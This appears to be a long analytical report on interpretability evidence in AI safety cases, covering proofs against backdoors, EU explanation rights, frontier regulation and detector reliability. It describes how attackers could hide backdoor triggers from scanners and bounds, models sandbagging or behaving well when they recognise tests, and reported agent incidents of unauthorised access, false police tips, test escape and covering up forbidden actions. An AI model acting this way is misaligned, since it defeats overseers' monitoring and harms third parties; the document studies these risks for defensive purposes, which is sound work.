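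An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose researchers have found that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies it. In a simplified version of the proof, a program goes through every combination of a possible largest number and a possible rival, 64² or 4,096 in all. For each combination, it uses the weights to calculate the least attention the largest number could receive and the most that everything else could interfere with the answer. If the network would still be right in this worst case, the proof covers every input of that kind, including those nobody has run.

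Where the worst case is too bad, the program can't count the inputs as correct, even if the network gets them right. A proof that covered 95% of the inputs would leave out about 840,000, and any of those could trigger a backdoor. To certify that the model has no backdoor, the developer would have to prove that no input produces the forbidden behaviour. That may be easier than proving that every answer is correct, but a single gap in the proof could still hide a trigger.

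The researchers found that understanding more about the network generally led to more efficient proofs. But these networks had only one layer and no MLPs, and even there, they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the network writes after it attends to a number.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. An explanation leaves out many small effects in the weights that follow no known pattern, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the wrong direction. If there are 100 such effects, each no larger than 0.01, the proof must allow for a total error of 1. If their directions were random, the total would usually be about 0.1, because random errors largely cancel. With 10,000 effects, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is about 1, so the gap grows with the size of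 the model. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer could at most double the error it receives, the proof must allow for 20 layers multiplying it by about a million.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A shorter proof means a simpler explanation, and a tighter bound means a more accurate one.

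One proposal is to replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. In the example with 100 small effects, an estimate would allow for an error of about 0.1 instead of 1. This could make the method work on larger models, but it is risky for backdoors. An attacker can make all the small effects push the same way when the trigger is present, which produces the total of 1 that the estimate rules out as too unlikely. Anyone making a heuristic argument would have to find this arrangement in the weights and account for it.

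### Running only the part that people understand

A developer might leave out the parts of a model that nobody understands, to avoid having to prove anything about them. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, the argument goes, they could build a substitute from that part and run it alone. Any backdoor in the remaining 0.1% would be gone, and the developer would only have to show that the substitute is safe. The substitute would not have to match the original in everything, as long as it was good enough for useful work, such as helping to research the part left out.

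Current substitutes are far from that. Those used in circuit tracing often predict a different next token than the original model does, and they keep the original's attention layers, where a backdoor could remain.

A deeper objection is that a reconstruction can contain more than people have understood. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from labelled features and their exact strengths, but people rarely look closely at the strengths. Suppose 50 features are active and the computer stores each strength in 16 bits. A reader who distinguishes only eight levels of strength uses three of those bits and ignores 13. Across the 50 features, that leaves 650 uninterpreted bits, enough to hold five copies of a 128-bit trigger.

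The developer could round every strength to one of the eight levels before running the substitute. That would discard the unread bits but would probably reduce performance somewhat. Rounding would not help if a label were slightly wrong, for example if a feature labelled "dates" responded unusually strongly to one particular date. Many small rules that each make sense can also combine in unexpected ways. A figure such as 99.9% doesn't rule out these problems, because it normally measures how well the explanation accounts for ordinary text, which contains no triggers.

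Under a stricter definition, researchers would understand a part of the model only if they could replace it with a program that does what their explanation describes and nothing else. The argument that the model has no backdoor would then be much stronger, and people could inspect the program or prove things about it. But the researchers would have to rewrite nearly everything that makes the model useful, which is much more work than labelling its features.

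### How near this comes to a certificate

No existing method can certify that a large language model has no backdoor. Proofs come closest to the kind of guarantee needed, but researchers have only produced them for tiny networks. A proof would need an explanation of the model's behavior that covers every input, including any an attacker might choose. Humans would not have to understand the explanation if a trusted program could check the proof.

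For now, a developer can make narrower claims. If a scanner that looks for fixed trigger phrases finds nothing, the developer can report that result and how often the scanner finds planted phrases of that kind. Scanning makes some attacks harder and is worth including in a safety case. But an attacker who reads the safety case can choose a trigger based on tone or topic instead, and the measured detection rate would not apply to that trigger.

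Evidence about how the developer trained the model could fill part of the gap. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove to the customer that they ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The customer would supply the random numbers, or several independent parties would generate them together, so that the trainer could not use them to hide a backdoor. Producing such a proof would take considerably more computation than the training. The method also works only when the customer can specify the whole procedure in advance, and most customers depend on the trainer's expertise for that. The proof would not rule out a backdoor caused by poisoned examples in the agreed data, because it would show only that the trainer followed the procedure.

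## Explaining a model to regulators, decision makers and affected people

Whether a model has been explained depends on the audience, unlike facts about the model itself, such as whether it contains a backdoor. Someone refused a loan needs to know how to challenge the refusal, while the bank's staff need to know when to distrust the system. Regulators want developers to justify the risks they take. The executive who approves a model has to understand its safety case well enough to answer for the decision.

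### What a refused applicant is entitled to

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions that significantly affect them and that a computer makes without human involvement, such as refusing an online credit application. Under Article 22, the person can usually give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase requires.

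The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency said that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain how the agency had arrived at the score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what else the agency had to tell her.

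The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because the main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision. A complex formula or algorithm does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. A company can't avoid the duty by saying its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

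Under this standard, an explanation must be both faithful and comprehensible. CK had received a readable explanation, but it was inconsistent with the refusal. The Court said that if the actual profiling had produced a different result from the score she received, the agency had to explain the difference. The explanation does not have to be complete, since a description of every step would fail the standard.

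### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a large neural network to assess loan applications, and the network rejects Clara's. She earns 42,000, has been in her job for two years and lives in a poor part of the city. The lender reruns her application, changing one entry each time. The network approves it if she earns 60,000, if she has been in her job for four years, or if she lives in a different postcode. The table shows how the Court's reasoning would probably apply to several explanations.

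| What the lender gives Clara | Would it be enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | No | She can't understand them |
| A record of every calculation | No | It is accurate but far too long |
| "We gave your data equal weight" | No | It does not explain how her data led to the refusal |
| "We prefer applicants with professional jobs" | No | The network did not apply this rule |
| "You would have got the loan on 60,000" | Probably not | It is true but does not mention her job history or postcode |
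| A list of the data used, with all three changes that would have led to approval | Probably | She can see what counted against her and what to contest |

A lender could mislead Clara without lying. Each of the three changes would have led to approval, so a lender that wanted to avoid questions about postcodes could mention only income. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. An explanation that leaves out Clara's postcode fails that requirement and hides what may be her best ground for complaint.

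The lender can produce the acceptable explanation without looking inside the network. It can find the income threshold by testing an income halfway between one the network refuses and one it approves, then repeating this on the half where the decision changes. Six runs narrow a range of 58,000 to less than 1,000. This works if the network switches from refusal to approval only once as income rises. A neural network may switch more than once, so the lender should also test other incomes in the original range.

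Explaining a decision is harder when a language model reads the whole application, because it may use information that has no box on the form. For example, it could infer Clara's sex from her first name. Some of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained inferred sex from ordinary requests. The lender could test for this by changing the name, but only if it thinks to do so. Examining the model's internals might suggest what to test.

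An accurate explanation of one step can also miss a problem with an earlier one. In the loan experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, one copy of a model learned to write more critical summaries of applicants of certain nationalities, and a second copy used those summaries to decide on the loans. If a lender told such an applicant that the system had refused them because of weaknesses in their summary, that would be true of the second copy but would not reveal that nationality had influenced the summary. The Court's standard covers the procedure that led to the result, so the lender would have to explain both steps.

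### Who can check the explanation

CK had good reason to doubt what the agency told her, and the Vienna court wanted her to be able to check it. The court's expert recommended that she receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could see whether it had treated her consistently.

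Such a list could contain other people's data, and a formula may be a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company that raises either objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets, which Austrian law had.

Under this arrangement, Clara could get a short explanation that she can use, and an authority with access to the model could check whether it is true by rerunning her application. But the ruling does not require authorities to do this check, and an authority that looks only at whether the explanation is clear could approve a false one.

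### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for credit assessment, employment and education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken".

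Article 86 can cover decisions that a person makes with a system's help, whereas the GDPR right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a loan officer had refused Clara after reading the network's recommendation, she might have needed Article 86 to get an explanation. The new right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, considers what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, and concludes that it could still be useful.

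The wording could also allow a weaker explanation. A bank might say that its loan officer relied mostly on a risk score, without explaining the score, and argue that this described the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. An unexplained score would give them little help in doing so.

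Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date for the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying the systems in Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027. People may therefore find it difficult to use the right it grants before then.

### What a bank must know about a system it uses

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit model from a software company, the bank is the deployer. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances likely to reduce its accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs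 for particular groups of people.

The Act does not say that every system must be able to explain its output. The instructions must describe any such ability "where applicable", so a provider could comply by giving reliable information about when the system makes mistakes. A bank deciding whether to trust a recommendation may find this more useful than an account of the model's internal features. If the model is much less accurate for self-employed applicants, for example, the bank can have a person check all their applications.

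Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that human oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Overseers therefore have to catch mistakes that other safeguards missed, possibly including ones that nobody predicted.

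Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards that providers would follow were late. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, gives the old and new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those listed in Annex III, including credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
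| Products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use when its compliance date arrives is generally exempt from the rules until someone significantly changes its design. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit model that does not meet Article 13, although the GDPR would still give refused applicants a right to an explanation. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

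### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

Article 14 assumes that people who can interpret a system will oversee it better, but experiments give this only limited support. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at anticipating its predictions. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

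In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied people who worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school admissions test. People did better with the system's help, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

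An invented example shows how overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose an AI system recommends whether to approve each of 100 loans and gets 80 right. Without explanations, the loan officer wrongly overrules eight of the 80 good recommendations and corrects ten of the 20 bad ones, so 82 final decisions are right. With explanations, the officer trusts the system more and overrules only four good recommendations, but also corrects only six bad ones, so 82 decisions are again right. Overall accuracy is the same, but the officer now misses 14 of the system's mistakes instead of ten. Since Article 14 is concerned with detecting such mistakes, testers should count the missed ones separately.

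Both experiments show that how well a person can predict a model is not a reliable measure of how well they can oversee it. Being able to predict a model is one form of comprehensibility, but an overseer also needs to recognise when its answer is wrong. The experiments used older and simpler systems than today's language models, and neither shows that explanations are always unhelpful. A provider that wants to claim its explanations support oversight should plant mistakes in the system's output and compare how many of them people catch with and without the explanations.

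### What regulators of frontier models ask for

Clara's explanation concerns one decision, but regulators of frontier models ask about the risks of a whole model, including risks to people who may never have used it. In the EU, the most detailed guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, and according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the Act that the code covers since 2 August 2026.

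Developers that sign the code agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The report must justify accepting those risks and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer be valid, much as a safety case does. Developers also agree to reduce the chance that a model deceives them during testing, for example by sandbagging, but they can choose how. The code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red teaming and model organisms, all of which can rely on behaviour alone. It lists a transparent chain of thought as a possible safety measure but does not require evidence from activations.

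California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) relies mainly on publication. Developers must publish risk management frameworks and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to examine a model's internals.

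SB 53 nevertheless creates a duty that interpretability could help developers meet. The incidents they must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers can report only the deception they notice, so if a model writes nothing suspicious and its developer does not examine its activations, the regulator may not learn of the deception even if the law is working as intended.

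There are good reasons not to make interpretability compulsory yet: the methods are immature, and lawmakers would struggle to specify what companies should do. A law that required a sparse autoencoder, for example, would have forced developers to keep using a tool that simpler probes outperformed at detecting harmful requests. A lighter rule could require developers to disclose which interpretability methods they used and what they found, which would prevent them from leaving out unwelcome results. If a developer had detected signs that its model recognised most of its safety tests, a regulator who saw only the good test scores would not know how much to discount them.

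### Whether the person who approves a model understands it

The executive who approves a model for release can't read all the evidence behind a large safety case. Barrett and colleagues propose requiring the executive to write a short argument that they understand enough to make the decision. It would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for considering it rather than another. An executive who fully understood a proposal to release a model to everyone could still make a poor decision if nobody had considered releasing it only to trusted customers.

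Executives would have to support their statements by demonstrating five abilities. Suppose part of a safety case relies on the FIBS probe to detect lies about hidden goals. The auditors asked the new model about 100 possible goals, and the probe flagged none of its denials. The right-hand column shows what the tests might look like in this example.

| Ability | What the executive might have to do |
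|---|---|
| Reason | Show why the lack of flags makes a hidden goal less likely |
| Explain | Describe the argument in their own words to someone who doubts it |
| Predict | Say how the conclusion would change if the probe caught only half of the lies, not the published 94% |
| Challenge | Point out that the auditors may not have listed the right goal |
| Revise | Decide whether a narrower release would still be justified if the evidence became weaker |

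The prediction requires little arithmetic. If a particular denial had a 2% chance of being a lie, the absence of a flag would reduce that to about 0.1% with the published rates, but only to about 1% if the probe caught half of all lies. An executive who can't say whether that difference matters doesn't understand what the safety case depends on.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest ways to reveal superficial understanding. The executive could defend the case without help from an AI system, or look for the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI system has written. The executive should also record any unease about the case, even if they can't explain it. That unease should prompt a search for awkward facts that someone has left out, because leaving them out can make a case seem coherent.

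Nobody has to understand the whole case, so the executive can rely on a specialist for part of it, provided they know what that part contributes and can justify their trust in the specialist. They would also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. The design of the FIBS probe could go on the list without causing concern, since the case relies only on the probe's error rates. But the decision does depend on whether those rates hold for the new model. If the executive doesn't understand that question, they must find out more, justify relying on someone who does, or refuse to decide.

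Simplifications need the same test. Barrett and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea that a false description can be "true enough" when leaving out details makes the important structure easier to see. This differs from an assumption, which people accept for the sake of argument and which may turn out to be true. The rule that a network approves exactly those applicants who earn more than 50,000 may be true enough to forecast lending, but not to certify that the network contains no secret exceptions. Interpretability researchers also simplify when they label a feature "Texas". The label is true enough if the safety argument doesn't rely on what it leaves out.

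The proposal addresses a real weakness in safety cases, but its developers have not shown what matters most, that executives who pass the tests make better choices. They worked through the robotics company's decision and a much more uncertain argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and found that doing so improved the decisions and the safety arguments. Even an executive who understands a safety case perfectly could be wrong about the model if the interpretability evidence in the case is unfaithful. The tests measure only whether the executive understands the argument, so someone else still has to check the evidence.

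### How much of the truth people need

A clear but false explanation can hide a serious reason to object to a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), using a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but cited correlated information instead of race and gender. People familiar with bail decisions were much more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations than after reading ones that revealed what it relied on.

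Natural language autoencoders create a similar risk, because their explanations are fluent and often contain invented details. A regulator may find the statement that a model "wants to help the user" more persuasive than a probe's score, even if only the probe has a measured error rate. On this view, people should not receive an explanation unless someone has tested whether it is faithful.

The opposing view is that the law is meant to let people contest decisions and hold organisations to account, and that they can do both without a full account of what caused a decision. Ward lists contestability as one of several purposes of interpretability, alongside predicting a model's behaviour and investigating accidents. Someone refused a loan by a human officer can ask for reasons, check the facts, and appeal if the reasons are bad, all without knowing what happened in the officer's brain. The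 bank remains responsible for the decision. Requiring a fuller explanation when a computer decides could prevent lenders from using systems that are more accurate and easier to test than their staff.

This argument is a good reason not to demand complete explanations, but it doesn't justify unfaithful ones. If the lender falsely tells Clara that it refused her because of her income, she may spend a year looking for a better-paid job when she should have complained about the use of her postcode. She needs to know what would have changed the decision, not how the network combines a million weights. The comparison with a human officer also favours the computer here, because we can rerun the network's decision with one fact changed, but not the officer's.

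For AI agents that act on their own, accountability may require much more. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI systems harder to scrutinise. They begin with a series of incidents. OpenAI's internal agents worked together for several days to get unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents gave the police a false tip and used security flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers. Google's Gemini model escaped from an outside company's test and then hacked into several businesses.

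Someone investigating the false tip would want to know why the agent sent it. The agent might have believed the tip, treated the police department as part of a simulation, or intended to mislead. The message could be the same in each case, but the developer would have to fix a different fault. Investigators could start with the agent's written reasoning, if it left any. If it left none, or if the reasoning did not reflect what the agent was doing, they would have to look in its activations.

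A court could hold the developer liable without settling that question, just as courts make companies pay for harm from defective products even if no one was careless. Liability would compensate victims and give developers a strong reason to prevent further incidents. But it would not show them how to prevent those incidents, and it would come too late for the harms that safety cases are mainly meant to prevent. It also works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the agent.

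Investigators could rerun the agent with different instructions, or without any hint that it was in a simulation, and see whether it still sent the tip. That would show which circumstances mattered, much as Clara's lender found out about her postcode, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent meant to mislead the police. To test that, they would have to identify the intention inside the model, change it, and check whether the agent's behaviour changed too.

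## Whether imperfect interpretability evidence can support a safety case

Every method of reading a model's internals misses some of what researchers are looking for. A safety case can still use an imperfect method, as long as the rest of the case doesn't fail in the same situations. In 2025, senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagreed in public about how strong such evidence could ever be. Both laboratories have since shifted from trying to understand whole models to developing narrower tools for current safety problems.

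### A brain scan or one layer among several

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that developers would be able to give a model a "brain scan", a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model to diagnose a problem, train it further to fix the problem, and scan it again to see whether the fix worked, much as doctors use MRI before and after treatment. However, retraining a model until its scan is clean can make its faults harder to detect. Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models, such as those at ASL-4.

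On this view, behavioural tests can't replace the scan, because a deceptive model would behave well on purpose. Amodei compares testing a model by talking to it with looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers are of some use, but nobody would rely on them. A scan of the model's internals might also let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. At present, they learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding it.

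The tools were a long way from this. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He still bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. A laboratory that met this goal would still miss some problems, and it would have to state which ones in its safety cases.

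Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered this kind of argument in May 2025, having given up an earlier belief that interpretability was the way to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda accepts that a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, and that faking its internal processes looks harder. But Nanda thinks people who argue this way focus on the flaws of behavioural tests and overlook equally basic flaws in interpretability. Researchers have no correct answers to check their explanations against, and their tools always leave some error. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits alongside their tidier structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidier part, but can't be sure. A capable model might also arrange its computation so that known tools can't read it.

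Nanda's most important point for safety cases is that finding misalignment is easier than proving its absence. One confirmed example is strong evidence that a model is unsafe, but finding none is little evidence of safety, because nobody knows whether ruling out deception requires understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard of high reliability, and doubts that current research will reach it for superintelligent systems by any method, internal or behavioural. Nanda allows that breakthroughs could change this, perhaps with help from AI systems that do research.

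Nanda therefore recommends several imperfect layers of defence. Probes use so little compute that they can run on every conversation. When a probe flags one, a more compute-intensive check can follow, such as a second model that reads the chain of thought. Interpretability can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers then confirm by other means. But in May 2025 Nanda did not think interpretability was the best place to start, because monitoring the chain of thought looked like an easier way to improve safety.

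Amodei and Nanda agree that interpretability can find faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams looked for a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. Multiple teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei and Nanda disagree about whether finding no faults could ever be strong evidence of safety. Later measurements support Nanda's doubts: probes have missed many lies that models were trained to tell, and most individual claims produced by the natural language autoencoders released for open models had no support in the text. But those results are for the tools of 2026, and Amodei's bet extends to at least 2030.

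### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team says it now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and tries the simplest method that might solve them. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summarised the underlying judgement more bluntly, saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

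The change came largely from the team's own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could rebuild an activation. The scores improved, but Nanda and colleagues could not say what a smaller but nonzero error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned more from practical tests, such as one where simple probes outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. They now want projects to have a proxy task, a test with a clear result where success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal.

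In their leading example, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed out that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

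The steering explained almost nothing about how the model worked, but it would have been very useful in a safety case. It supplied an undercutting defeater for the reassuring 0%, and then a better estimate of 8%. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly removed the test awareness, or lower, because altering a model's activations might cause some misbehaviour that would not otherwise occur.

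Some researchers thought the team was giving up too much. A commenter on the announcement argued that nobody can predict the benefits of the most important scientific work, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to justify a theory by its uses before inventing it. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious work should continue and might succeed with more time.

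*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who take the pragmatic approach do the extra work of reading a model's internals, but must compete with behavioural methods that don't require it. The field then keeps whatever methods perform best, even if they add nothing to anyone's understanding. The essay cites natural language autoencoders as a method that fails because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and because the explanation may be invented.

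A safety case needs to compare interpretability tools with methods that take fewer resources. If a monitor that reads transcripts already catches every case that a probe catches, the probe adds nothing. But comparing accuracy alone could rule out a useful tool, because a less accurate detector may catch cases that a more accurate one misses.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a change in its interpretability team's priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year it has moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models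 think and how training generalises.

Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment. As models solve harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, developers may catch fewer problems by reading text. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such an incident, a developer often needs to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A brain scan may still be possible, and narrower tools might even be enough to meet Anthropic's goal for 2027. But for now, both laboratories are building tools that will supply only part of the evidence in a safety case.

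### When a weak signal helps

How much a second detector adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose one detector misses a share *m*₁ of deceptive cases and another misses a share *m*₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one detector says nothing about whether the other will miss too, and it is 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. The chance that a deceptive case gets past both is:

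P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The table applies this to two detectors that each miss 20% of deceptive cases. The last column shows the probability that a case is deceptive when neither detector raises an alarm, assuming a 2% starting probability and no false alarms.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Share of one detector's misses that the other catches | 2% chance of deception becomes |
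|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 20% | None | 0.41% |

If the two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many deceptive cases get past both as with equally accurate but independent detectors. A safety case that multiplied the two miss rates would understate the remaining risk by a factor of three. The correlation can also be negative if one detector is strongest where the other is weakest, and at −0.25 no deceptive case would get past both.

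A modest correlation matters even more when a developer adds a weak detector to a good one. Suppose a monitor that reads transcripts misses 10% of deceptive cases and a probe misses 50%. If their misses are independent, adding the probe halves the share of cases that get through, from 10% to 5%. If their misses have a correlation of one third, the formula gives 5% + 5% = 10%, so the probe catches nothing that the monitor missed.

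Researchers know little about how strongly the failures of methods that read text correlate with those of methods that read activations, because most published results give each detector's accuracy separately. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of method fail on different cases. In the FIBS experiment on hidden goals, for example, the probe caught 94% of lies that a text monitor could have caught only by chance.

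Other results suggest that detectors share weaknesses. When Cooney and colleagues moved from lies that models told on instruction to lies that models had learned in training, both probes lost much of their accuracy, and so did a detector that used only the model's answers to follow-up questions. Detectors with quite different inputs can therefore all deteriorate under the same conditions, perhaps because researchers developed them on lies that were easy to label. This result does not give a value for ρ, which depends on whether detectors miss the same individual lies.

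Shared blind spots limit how much adding layers can help. If five detectors each missed 20% of cases independently, together they would miss about 0.03%, which would meet Nanda's standard of 99.9%. But if 5% of deceptive cases leave no trace that any of the detectors can pick up, at least 5% will get through however many layers the developer adds.

Developers could use model organisms to measure how often detectors miss the same lies, with little extra work. Two detectors that each miss 20% of 200 known lies should miss about eight of the same lies if their errors are independent, and about 24 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A safety case that relies on several detectors should report the number of shared misses along with each detector's accuracy. That number would still apply only to lies like those in the test.

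### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

Anthropic has tried to write arguments of this kind for deployed models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act against its developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was a practice exercise. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 threshold for AI research ability, so its safety policy did not yet depend on the argument.

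Samuel Bowman later described the work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). It took six months, needed information from hundreds of people, and produced 60 pages covering nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Anthropic could not base the argument on the three traditional claims, which Bowman found inadequate for today's models: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that it is aligned, and that control measures would stop it.

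Resting a safety case on three pillars (capability, alignment and control) is attractive because any one of them would be enough. If each had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But the capability pillar has weakened, because current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. Bowman also found that a real deployment brought constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. A developer then has to combine partial arguments about capability, alignment and control for each pathway, and the chance of failure depends on how those arguments are connected.

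Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, illustrates the connections. For each pathway, it names factors that reduce the risk and estimates how strong each one is. It also makes four general claims that apply to all the pathways, and three of them show where evidence from inside the model comes in:

- Claim 1 is that Anthropic's usual way of training models probably won't soon produce one that coherently pursues dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing subtly misaligned models on purpose.
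- Claim 2 is that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.
- Claim 3 is that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined that assessment. Anthropic discusses the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, its awareness of being tested and the realism of the tests.

Only Claim 2 openly draws on interpretability. According to the claim as quoted by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the assessment used "interpretability investigations" together with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. If the interpretability work were worthless, Claim 1 would be largely unaffected, and Claim 2 would still have the other three kinds of evidence. Interpretability is therefore one layer among several here, as Nanda recommended.

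However, those other kinds of evidence all come from behaviour, and they would all be less convincing if the model had recognised the tests. Claim 2 therefore depends on Claim 3, which is mainly about the model's capabilities. The alignment and capability arguments are not independent, because a model able to fool the assessment would defeat both.

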